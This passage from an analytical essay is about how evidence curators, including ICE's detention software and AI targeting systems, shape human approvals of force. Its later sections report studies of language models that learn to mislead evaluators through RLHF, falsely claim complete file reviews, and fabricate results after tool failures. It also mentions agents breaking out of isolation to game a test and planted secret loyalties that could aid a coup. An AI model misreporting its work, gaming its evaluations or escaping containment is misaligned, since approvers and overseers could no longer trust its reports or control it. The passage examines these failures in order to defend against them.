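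A fuller account might not have defeated the resolution, since the attack of 2 August was real and only two senators voted no. But senators who knew that the second attack was doubtful, and that the first had followed raids run by the Pentagon, could well have refused the request as it stood and sent it back, insisting on a narrower text or on waiting for the daylight search. In 1968 many of them read NSA's chronology, which its compilers had filled with evidence for the second attack, and still weren't persuaded. This is only modest evidence of what they would have done in 1964, because four years of war had given them new reasons for suspicion.

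McNamara seems to have believed in the second attack. He had held up the strike until Sharp was satisfied, and HistoryNet reports that he still thought the attack probable in 1995 and wrote only in 1999 that it had not happened. He knew more about the raids than he told Congress, and if he captured its approval, he did so mainly through what he said about them. That charge is plausible, and stronger than any case that NSA captured the president's approval. Proving it would take evidence that he withheld information because he feared the senators would balk, since the wish to keep a covert programme secret could explain much of the same behaviour.

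## Changing the software behind the approval screen

NSA's summaries in 1964 distorted the account of one night, but an edit to approval software affects every later case, even if each item of evidence on the screen stays accurate. Whoever maintains the software can change the recommendation, the score at which a case counts as dangerous, the answers the approver can choose from, or which of those answers needs a written explanation, all without altering the approver's legal powers.

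The clearest evidence that such edits change decisions about force comes from US immigration detention. In June 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and holds people for deportation, edited a program that advises its staff on whom to detain, after which it never recommended release. Staff could still release anyone the law didn't require them to hold, but releases fell by about half.

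### A program meant to limit detention

ICE began testing the program, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012 and introduced it nationwide in January 2013. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), the Obama administration expected many officers to favour harsh enforcement and hoped the program would nudge them towards releasing people who posed little risk.

The law obliges ICE to detain some people whatever risk they pose. For others, it must decide case by case whether to hold them, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditions. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the procedure. Within 48 hours of an arrest, an officer enters the person's record and interview answers into a computer program. The program adds up points and rates the person's danger to the public and risk of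 absconding, each as low, medium or high. The original version then recommended release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". The officer agrees with the recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A detained person can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but this can take weeks or months.

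The supervisor is therefore the approver, and ICE headquarters, which writes the scoring rules, is the main curator. Headquarters also employs the supervisor, which complicates the question of capture.

The scoring rules reflected their designers' judgments from the start. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, report that in the first version a danger score of 0 to 4 counted as low and 5 to 11 as medium. The designers classed drunk driving as a low-severity offence, which would normally add two points, but gave it seven, the same as rape or homicide. A single drunk-driving charge therefore ruled out a recommendation of release, which required low ratings for both danger and flight risk. Few people met both requirements, because a low flight rating required many ties to the community. Of about 170,000 people in custody during the program's first 18 months, roughly one in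 80 qualified.

### Designing for agreement

ICE used 19 versions of the program between 2012 and 2016, though many barely differed. It made some of the important changes in response to staff objections. ICE judged the program partly by how often staff overrode it, which they did mostly to detain people. In January 2014 headquarters told field offices that it was bringing the scoring closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were making, so that supervisors would need to override it less often. The new version gave criminal records more weight, and fewer people got a low danger rating.

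Designers can make a program look more accurate by copying the staff's habits, which lowers the override rate. Suppose a program recommends release for 20 people in 100 and detention for 80. Staff follow every recommendation to detain, but they also detain 12 of the 20 people recommended for release, so they override the program in 12% of cases. The designers then change all 20 recommendations to detention, and staff release only four of those people. The override rate falls to 4%, but the program is no better at predicting who will abscond, and ICE detains 96 people instead of 92.

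At ICE, then, influence ran from the approvers to the curator as well as the other way.

A bigger revision followed in February 2015, after President Obama announced new enforcement priorities. The program stopped recommending bond. The revision replaced most of the old measures of flight risk, such as family ties and a stable address, with dates, above all whether the person had entered the country after 1 January 2014. Drug possession, previously a low-severity offence, now led to a medium danger rating, but ordinary traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, no longer counted towards the danger score.

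The phrase "medium risk" therefore had a new meaning for a supervisor who read it in March 2015. Someone who had arrived the previous summer and lived with relatives could no longer get a low flight-risk rating, however likely she was to appear in court. ICE had emailed its field office directors about the new scoring, but a supervisor who hadn't studied the scoring guide might still have taken the rating as a fresh assessment of the person.

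### The edit of June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured how releases changed when the release recommendation disappeared. The paper uses a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before a sudden change with decisions just after it. A gradual trend, such as a shift in whom ICE arrests, would not make releases drop suddenly on that date. The method can't rule out the effect of another change at the same moment, such as an unpublished instruction to field offices.

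Staff released about 10% of people, either outright or on bond, before 5 June 2017 and about 5% afterwards. Evans and Koulish, who obtained the scoring rules by suing the government, write in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the program affected nearly 400,000 people a year. If the same five-percentage-point drop applied to all of them, ICE would have detained about 20,000 more people a year.

Besides removing one recommendation, ICE changed the flight-risk scores and made the program refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often, Hausman reports. The program began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Many of these people would previously have received a recommendation of release or no firm recommendation, so officers should have rejected the new advice much more often if they were judging cases as before. They rejected it only slightly more often. Supervisors also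 became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, which offset part of that small increase.

The study has two important gaps. ICE's data contained no demographic details, so Hausman couldn't check whether the edit affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. He also couldn't separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations.

Before the edit, officers overrode the program's recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman contrasts them with bail judges in criminal cases, who in one study overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

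Koulish and Calvo found the same lopsided pattern in ratings from 2016. Officers disagreed with about 18% of low danger ratings and fewer than 2% of high ones. Their disagreement also responded to politics. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on 26 September 2016. Officers disagreed with 26% of low danger ratings on average over the surrounding weeks, but with 53% two days after the endorsement, even though the scoring rules had not changed.

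The program thus did little to persuade officers to release people and much more to support detention. Editing it to usually recommend release instead would probably have affected decisions less.

The edit also changed which officers had to write an explanation. Under the old version, an officer who wanted to detain a person with two low ratings often had to write down why the program was wrong. The edit removed the release recommendation, so that officer no longer had one to argue against. Where the program now advised detention, an officer who wanted to release someone had to write the explanation. This could have reduced releases even if nobody believed the scores, particularly in a busy office. Because the advice and the paperwork changed together, Hausman's comparison can't show how much each contributed.

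### What the New York records add

For a lawsuit, Hausman had earlier examined about 20,000 decisions by ICE's New York office. The figures below come from the *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020). "Low-risk" means rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | Everyone: detained without bond | Low-risk people: program recommended release | Low-risk people: detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
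| 2013 | 60% | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 73% | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 61% | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 0% | 97% |

Across the whole caseload, the sharpest change came in 2015, two years before ICE removed the release recommendation. By 2016 the New York office was detaining 94% of people without bond. The declaration compares January 2013 to June 2017 with the period after it, and finds that releases fell from 16% to under 2% of cases. That comparison makes 2017 look like the turning point because its first period averages the lenient early years with the strict later ones.

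The software may have contributed to the drop in 2015, since it last recommended bond that February and bonds became very rare. But the number of cases also halved that year under the new enforcement priorities, so ICE was probably arresting a different mix of people, and the software can't be blamed for the whole drop.

The 2017 change to the program mattered much more for low-risk people, but New York's staff had started to change their decisions before then. In the first five months of 2017, the program recommended release for 148 low-risk people. Over the whole year, the office released 33 low-risk people and set bond for three. Even if all 36 were among the 148, staff must have detained at least 112 of the people the program recommended releasing, or about three-quarters. The same calculation for 2016 gives a minimum of 43%.

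In their New York report, Koulish and Evans found that the share of recommendations supervisors overrode for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In February, the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history or risk. Overrides fell abruptly in June, when the new version of the software stopped giving staff release recommendations that they could reject.

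In New York, then, the edit partly recorded a policy that staff had already adopted, so the software was probably not the only reason low-risk people stayed in detention. This is consistent with Hausman's later finding of a sudden national drop, which shows that the edit, or something that coincided with it, had an effect of its own.

The records also show that in 2018 the new version of the program gave 144 of New York's 163 low-risk people the result "supervisor to determine". The office detained 158 of the 163, so in most of these cases supervisors detained the person without a recommendation to do so. These figures contradict the common claim that the program now recommends detention for everyone, which appears in the New York Civil Liberties Union's case summary *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* and, in similar form, in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically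 Recommends Detention*.

Vice also quotes a statement that the program could still recommend bond after the edit. In New York, it recommended bond in none of the 11,185 cases recorded after 13 February 2015.

### An instruction in the form of a recommendation

Headquarters plausibly had the motive that capture requires, because ICE wanted to detain more people and changed the program to match. It is harder to show that supervisors would have released more people if they had seen a fairer display.

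Staff would almost certainly have noticed that the program had stopped recommending release. Many would have taken the change as a sign of what their superiors wanted, especially after Kelly's memoranda. ICE officers lack a judge's independence, which Hausman suggests is one reason they are reluctant to override recommendations to detain. A supervisor who understood what her superiors wanted and detained a low-risk person was obeying a command. A fairer display, with a note that headquarters had removed the release option, might only have made that command clearer.

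Supervisors became more likely to overrule releases, which fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because they also saw the program's output and might have trusted it. The two explanations could be distinguished by telling some offices that the edit reflected no new policy and seeing whether their releases recovered. Supervisors in New York were already rejecting most of the release recommendations, which suggests that many needed no persuasion or orders to do so.

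A command can become something closer to deception as the staff changes. Officers who worked through June 2017 could remember the old version. An officer hired in 2019 would have seen the risk program recommend only detention, and might reasonably have assumed that it sometimes recommended release but had rated this person too dangerous. If that officer would have released the person knowing how the program worked, the approval begins to look captured. Nobody has shown how often this happened.

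The 2015 rescoring could mislead people more easily than the 2017 edit. A missing release recommendation is easy to notice, while a "medium risk" rating appears to describe the person in the file even when the designers have changed it to suit enforcement priorities. But headquarters had told field directors about the new scores, and there is no direct evidence that it expected informed supervisors to refuse. Orders from headquarters and the staff's own preference for detention explain the ICE case better than capture does.

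### Why ICE's choice of method mattered

Even if every supervisor understood the edit as an order, giving that order through software still mattered. The regulations require an individual decision for each person whom the law allows ICE to release, so a memorandum telling staff to detain all of them would have openly contradicted the rule. The edited program produced nearly the same result, but every file still contained two risk ratings, an officer's response and a supervisor's decision.

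A written order also gives people something to challenge. In 2012, for example, ICE agents sued the Obama administration over memoranda that limited whom they should pursue. After the 2017 edit, a supervisor still handled one person at a time, and detaining any single person could look like an ordinary use of discretion. Only someone who could compare many cases or read the program's rules could see the pattern.

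Evans and Koulish went to court for the scoring rules, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had to sue ICE for the data on New York. The union filed its case against the detention practice in February 2020, more than two and a half years after the software edit. Hausman concludes that officials can use algorithmic recommendations to change policy without public notice, and suggests that they make such changes openly.

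Responsibility also became harder to assign, because headquarters could truthfully say that supervisors made every decision, and a supervisor could just as truthfully say that the program had influenced those decisions.

### The court order and the program's status in 2026

The New York lawsuit *Velesaca v. Decker* accused ICE of jailing almost everyone it arrested without the individual assessment the law requires. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that, according to the NYCLU, ordered ICE's New York office to end its "no-release policy". The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (March 2022) announced a settlement in which ICE agreed to decide each case individually.

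Very little changed after the settlement. Newsday reports that between the settlement and February 2025 the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%. In the last 14 months of that period, the office released one person and set no bonds, according to the plaintiffs' figures in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). In mid-2025 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way".

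According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE must now agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the court will extend its monitoring by one day for each day ICE fails to comply. The group's summary of the settlement lists duties for officers, such as training, written assessments and attention to a person's disabilities, but doesn't mention restoring the release recommendation.

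Restoring the release recommendation would probably have achieved little by itself, since New York's staff had been rejecting most such recommendations in early 2017. A fairer display helps when approvers want to use the information. A court order to consider release led to almost no releases at this office, so the main obstacle seems to have been the people deciding and their instructions.

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the program in 2026, or in what form. The New York data on its recommendations end in September 2019, and the accounts of the 2025 ruling cover release rates, not the software. The question still matters because ICE is holding far more people. The Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste*, from October 2026, describes detention as having reached unprecedented levels.

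### What a targeting vendor can control

ICE's own headquarters ordered the edits to its program. Armies increasingly buy decision software from companies, so a vendor might be able to make similar edits, with or without the customer's knowledge. Besides Maven, Palantir makes Target Workbench, an application that the US Air Force uses to develop targets. Company engineers demonstrated it in June 2025 to a reporter for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

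One component, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians may be. The engineers said the customer decides how far from the target to search, which data to search and how many times to run the check. The data always include the US military's global No Strike List. Optional AI tools can also search drone footage, social media posts or reports from aid groups for signs of civilians. An officer confirms or rejects what the AI finds, and later checks can then include it.

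These settings can decide what an approver learns. A search within 100 metres covers a quarter of the area of a search within 200 metres, yet both can end with the same message that the software found no concerns. The choice of data matters as much, because the No Strike List can be out of date, as the article notes. If a school is missing from the list, a check against that list alone will not find it, while a second data set with recent photographs might. Palantir presents this as a reason to add sources, and more sources could well have helped at Minab.

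By Palantir's account, the customer holds the most obvious controls. But within the customer's organisation, the person who approves a strike may not be the one who configures the check. If the staff who nominate targets also choose the radius, they can make their own nominations look safer without Palantir's help. An officer who wrongly rejects an AI detection of children in a courtyard could also keep that detection out of later checks. The approver would need to see the radius, the list of data sets and the rejected detections to judge how far to trust a result of "no concerns".

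Other settings are more likely to stay with the vendor, though the article doesn't discuss who controls them. These include how confident the AI must be before it marks a figure as a possible civilian, what the screen shows when the AI is unsure, and the default radius. An update to the underlying model could also change which civilians it detects without changing how the screen looks, much as the label "medium risk" stayed the same after ICE changed the scores.

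Customers may struggle to notice changes to the software. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed military decision software from Palantir and other companies, but acknowledged that they lacked exact information about how each system works. They warned that commanders may also lack this information, or may understand a system but not its latest version. They also pointed out that AI can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany, where the buildings and landscape look different. Officers cannot always see when performance has declined.

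A customer that can set the radius within which the software looks for civilians, but can't test the model that detects them, still depends on the vendor to know what a blank result means. The customer could reduce that dependence without access to the source code by testing every update on its own images, including some with known civilians. This would work only if the customer learned about each update before officers relied on it.

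A contract can settle much of this by specifying who may install updates, whether the customer receives a record of every change, and whether it can keep its data and settings if it moves to another company. A product demonstration can't show which of these terms the Pentagon has secured. The replacement of Anthropic's model shows that the Pentagon can change at least some of Maven's components. It would have fewer alternatives if it came to distrust the whole platform, because Maven has absorbed several older systems.

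### Whether vendors have steered approvals

Neither the magazine's report nor the review by Probasco and colleagues describes a vendor altering a targeting display to win approvals. That is only weak evidence that no vendor has done so, because neither was investigating vendors for misconduct. The magazine was covering a product demonstration, and Probasco and colleagues were advising commanders on safe use. Detecting such a change would require records of past software versions and of what officers saw at the time, and outsiders had to sue to get comparable records from ICE.

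The risk is therefore inferred from what vendors could do and what they might gain. The ICE case is evidence for one part of it, since releases fell when an organisation edited a recommendation program without changing the staff's legal powers. But a company might not have the same effect on military officers. ICE's staff worked for the people who ordered the edit and mostly agreed with its direction, whereas a commander doesn't work for Palantir and has no reason to treat a software update as an order. A vendor would have to rely on the commander trusting the software or not noticing the change.

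A vendor could also have a reason to change the software without wanting any particular strike. ICE's designers changed their program partly because their superiors counted overrides as failures. An army that judged a vendor by how often officers accept its recommendations would create the same pressure, as in the earlier example of the missing photographs. Judging the vendor by how many civilians its software failed to identify would give it a better incentive, but the army would have to investigate its strikes and count the civilians it had hit.

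## When the recommending system presents its own case

ICE's risk program scored people whom officers had already arrested, and Palantir's civilian check searches around a target that somebody has already proposed. A large language model could instead search the intelligence for candidates, pick one, summarise the evidence about him and recommend his arrest. The same system would then make the recommendation and select the evidence that human approvers use to judge it.

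When different people nominate a target, summarize the evidence and recommend action, one of them may catch another's error. Suppose software mistakes a man who delivers bread for a bomb courier. An analyst who writes the summary by hand may notice that every stop on his route is a grocer's shop. If one model does everything, it will probably nominate him, describe his stops as drop-offs and recommend arrest. The approver then sees a summary and a recommendation that agree, but their agreement is almost no evidence that he is a courier, because both rest on the same misreading. She also depends on the model's account of its own work, including which records it opened and which searches failed.

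A system that both recommends force and presents the evidence for it could mislead the human approver in three ways. Training could teach it to write whatever gets approved, without anyone intending this. It could have aims of its own and shape the display to serve them. Or someone could have built in a loyalty that the approver doesn't know about. There is far more evidence for the first than for the other two.

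### Learning what gets approved

Suppose a system recommends force in 100 cases, of which 60 meet the legal standard. It can describe each case in a plain style, which states the doubts, or in a confident style, which leaves most of them out. The approver responds as follows:

| Summary style | Rightful approvals (of 60) | Wrongful approvals (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 8 | 62 |
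| Confident | 57 | 24 | 81 |

The developer treats each approval as a success. After every batch of cases, training makes each style more common in proportion to how often it won approval. If the system starts by using both styles equally, the ratio of confident to plain summaries after $n$ batches is

$$\left(\frac{0.81}{0.62}\right)^n.$$

After ten batches the ratio is more than 14 to 1, so about 94% of the summaries are confident. Nobody asked the system to hide doubts, and it doesn't need a concept of doubt to do so. Confident summaries also get slightly more *rightful* approvals, so a developer who looked only at those would still think the system was improving.

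The 19 extra approvals are captured if the plain summaries are fair and every case approved with a plain summary would also be approved with a confident one. Three of the 19 cases did meet the standard, so a captured approval can occasionally lead to the right result.

A different reward would reverse the outcome. If the developer added a point for each rightful approval and subtracted one for each wrongful approval, the plain style would score 46 and the confident style 33. But the developer would have to find out afterwards which cases had met the standard, which is much harder than counting approvals.

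The approver's scrutiny may also weaken over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve anything fluent. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training favours confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. The paper bases this argument on related research on automation and does not measure the loop itself.

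### An experiment from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this mechanism on real people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with access to the passage but only three minutes for each answer. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model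 before or after its training.

The reading model had two versions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward depended on only the two simplest tests, to simulate a hurried reviewer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval rate | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
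| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

The models barely got better at the tasks. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and that evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. When the researchers instead rewarded models for correct answers, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

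The models are now very old. Each had about seven billion parameters, and the reading model was a version of Llama 2. The evaluators gave only a verdict of right or wrong, under the experimenters' time limits. But they had the passage, so in principle they could catch a selective quotation, whereas an approver often has only the summary.

### What models reported in 2026

More recent studies have compared what models write about their work with records of what they did. The setup closest to an approval file is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave twelve models sets of files to review, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and asked each to explain how it had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's text limit. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to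 it reached the model.

Even by that lenient measure, 68% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading. In about half of the incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in roughly another quarter, it didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

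Across the pooled runs, 366 covered every file and 622 left files unread without disclosing it. An approver who assumed the search was complete whenever a report listed no unread files would therefore have been wrong 63% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. When a model falsely reported a complete review, it missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% when it had covered every file. When it reported a gap, it missed 77%, but readers at least knew that the review was partial. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Instructing a model to delegate parts of the work to copies of itself improved coverage but did not make the remaining incomplete reports more honest.

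Smyth and colleagues made these scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In everyday programming the rate is lower but still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between programmers and AI systems, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that the AI systems had retracted when users objected, the most common fault was overstating success.

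AI companies run similar tests. Anthropic gave models transcripts of programming work that showed clear signs of failure and asked for a summary, according to its June 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5. Testers chose transcripts in which an earlier model had misled the user. Most previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 gave them much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8.

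Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a decline in model reports that clearly contradicted the model's actions. On a shared set of training tasks, such reports appeared in 0.59% of episodes for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

This figure is hundreds of times smaller than the one from the file reviews, mostly because the two measure different things. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear contradictions, and its figure is calculated over all episodes, including those where the model finished the job and had nothing to conceal. The 80% figure covers only reviews that left files unread. The trend at Anthropic looks encouraging, but the broader measures matter more to an approver, because a single unsupported "no civilians seen" could be enough to make her consent.

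Wording can also mislead without making a false claim. In one of Anthropic's tests, a data-analysis program treated missing ages as zero. Mythos 5 noticed and told the user that the zeros lowered the average, but it kept them and called this a "convention". Opus 4.8 fixed the error and explained the change. If software turned a blank "occupants" entry in a strike file into a zero, the approver would need to see it identified as an error.

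Some of the problem seems fairly easy to reduce. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a search or another tool failed without returning an error, the model invented a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. When the tool's response stated that it had failed, the model reported the failure honestly. If a search of a no-strike list times out, it should therefore return an error message, not an empty page. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found far fewer unsupported claims when models followed a structured policy for reporting their evidence.

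### What this means for decisions about force

Wen's evaluators judged programs and answers to reading questions, and the 2026 studies examined software work and file reviews, so none of these studies tested decisions about force. Holbrook's drone experiment simulated a decision to kill, but its robot gave random advice and did not select evidence. These studies also don't show whether any army tunes a model on its officers' approvals.

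A general-purpose model might mislead its military approvers even without further training by an army, because it keeps habits from its original training, including training on human ratings. Smyth and colleagues think training may reward the appearance of a finished job, but they did not test this. They report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and later trained models to admit failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

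Behaviour could be better or worse in military use. A targeting system might write to a fixed template with a mandatory line for every source, and its users would have training that Wen's evaluators lacked. But a commander who is wrongly told that a building is empty may never find out, whereas a programmer who is wrongly told that a bug is fixed can restart the program and see the same error. The existing evidence makes an unintended bias towards approval plausible in such a system, but gives little indication of how large it would be.

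### A system with aims of its own

A system that learns from approvals will mislead its approvers into consenting, wherever they are easiest to satisfy. A system with its own aims could mislead them into either approving or refusing. If it favoured one side in a conflict, it might hide evidence against that side so that approvers refuse to use force against it. Because such refusals could offset the approvals it wins by misleading, its overall approval rate could look normal.

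Misleading reports alone don't show that a model has such aims. The file-review study deliberately made no inference about intent, and a model that claims to have read everything could be repeating the kind of sentence that scored well in training. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, not pursue an independent goal, and found no long-term strategic deception.

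That is evidence against hidden aims in this model, but not strong evidence. Anthropic says its behavioural tests may miss problems that arise in very long tasks or when several AI systems work together, and an approval chain could involve both. The company also found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing side tasks undetected when testers asked it to, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

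Training can also lead a system to treat a good score as something close to an aim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Smyth and colleagues describe this as part of an attempt to game the test the agents were taking. Nobody had given the agents a political goal, but they pursued a score in ways their operators didn't want. If a targeting system pursued approvals as persistently, it would be hard to say whether it had aims of its own.

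### A hidden loyalty

The third danger requires a human conspirator. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought report on coups, think this would most likely be a senior executive at a leading AI company, though an official or a foreign power could also try. They worry mainly about military AI that obeys the conspirator, but they also mention that a secretly loyal system could give the conspirator's opponents misleading advice.

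An approver who can refuse is an obstacle to anyone who wants to misuse force, but misleading her is much easier than building a robot army. For example, a system loyal to a minister could prepare thorough files on his rivals and thin ones on his allies. Even if every statement in the files were true, she would approve more arrests of rivals because she had seen stronger cases against them. She might never see the evidence about his allies that would have made her suspicious.

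A system's secret loyalty would need to affect very few of the case files it prepares. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson argues that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing in a crisis. An approval chain could be even more vulnerable, since one warrant to detain an opposition leader might matter more than thousands of legitimate ones.

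In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Doing so took a lot of technical work, and the deceptions researchers could train into models were basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects this to change as AI takes over AI development, because an executive could then have the work done without human staff. By Anthropic's account, AI had not reached that point in September 2026, when the company judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. Detection methods may improve too, but Forethought worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models.

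A test that detects one danger may also miss another. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead through ordinary training. An army that screened its software for planted disloyalty could therefore clear a system that had learned to mislead people to win their approval.

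### What a model might do better than a human curator

A model can find and show evidence that a human curator would leave out. At Minab, software with access to both databases could have put the analyst's 2019 note beside the outdated entry. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, models that had read all the evidence for a planted defect mentioned the defect in their reports 83% of the time. The NSA's chronology of the Tonkin incident, by comparison, left out most of the relevant reports.

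The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and these studies did not give human analysts the same files. But the 83% figure suggests that the models failed mainly by not reading all the evidence, rather than by hiding it. When a model had not read all of it, its report mentioned the defect less than 2% of the time. An army could more easily make the software open every file, or list the ones it skipped, than change an analyst's loyalties. The software would still need access to the evidence. Under the secrecy rules at Hawija, a model working for the Dutch would have lacked the CIA's comment, just as the pilots did.

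The case for testing is stronger with a model than with a human analyst, because a tester can give the model the same file with and without a surveillance log, thousands of times, and see whether its summary changes. An inquiry can't ask an analyst to forget the log and write the summary again. Some of the checking can also be automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the records of the work behind it. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector works only if those records exist and the system under test can't alter them.

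Testing can miss rare failures. If a system misleads in one case in 1,000, a test of 3,000 random cases has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A system that passed could still mislead at close to that rate. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran war, that would mean about 13 misleading files. A loyalty that affected only files about one politician would probably not show up in a random sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

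Buyers also often learn about a model's tests from the company selling it. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An army that relies on such a card is itself judging from evidence the vendor prepared, so it would do better to test the model on its own cases. A second AI system that argued against each request might also expose omissions.

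The last argument is that a model has no career to protect. The CIA's analysts knew in 1964 that President Johnson disliked uncertainty, whereas a model can report uncertainty without risking a promotion. But training on approvals can create a similar pressure, and so can instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than the company's other recent models to make statements it knew were false when the operator's instructions called for them and the model judged the harm to be low. A false statement in a strike request should not count as low-harm, but a model with little information about the case might judge it harmless to leave out one doubtful sighting.

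A person who sees a warning being buried can also go to the press, which a model usually can't do. The reported warnings before the Minab strike became public because three people told CNN. Anthropic's behavioural tests treat it as a fault when a model leaks information unprompted to expose wrongdoing. That rule is sensible for software that often misjudges the information it is given, but it means a model that notices a buried warning will normally report it only to the people it works for.

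## What makes a second channel independent

An approver who doubts her display needs a *verification channel*, a way to learn about the case, or to check whether the display is misleading, without relying on the curator. It might be a telephone call to an officer who can see the building, or a satellite that the curator doesn't operate. Its value depends on *independence*. Two channels are independent if no single actor or fault can make both wrong in the same direction. The direction matters because channels that err in opposite directions contradict each other, which gives her a reason to ask questions, but she has no such reason if both wrongly show an empty building.

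### Four kinds of separation

Suppose again that a detective wants a warrant to raid a flat where he says the tenant keeps guns. The magistrate would like a second opinion.

A second channel has *separate collection* when it makes its own observations. If all the evidence comes from one informant, a second analyst who rereads his statement can catch a bad inference but not a lie.

*Separate processing* means that different people or software turn each channel's observations into findings. A second camera in the street adds little if the same program labels both recordings and mistakes children for adults.

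*Separate presentation* means the finding reaches the approver without passing through the curator's display. A housing officer may know the tenant has moved out, but if her note arrives as page nine of the police file, the detective who compiled the file has decided how likely the magistrate is to read it.

The last requirement is *separate control* over the careers and budgets of the people who run the channel. Imagine that the city sets up a unit to check applications for raids. It has its own watchers and analysts and reports straight to the magistrate. But the police commander whose squads request the raids also sets the unit's budget and approves its promotions. In its first year the unit contradicts eleven applications. The commander cuts its night shift and denies its head a promotion. Nobody alters a report, but the staff begin to write "inconclusive" where they would once have written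 "the tenant has left". Both channels now lean towards the raid, although an inspector who checked only the unit's equipment and reporting lines would find nothing wrong.

### Adding a check to the 100 cases

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 nominated cases meet the legal standard and the approver's threshold is 0.5. The curator's best rule was to flag all 30 of those cases and 30 of the other 70, which got 60 cases approved. To see how a check affects approvals, suppose the approver also has one that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a case meets the standard, and whose errors don't depend on the display.

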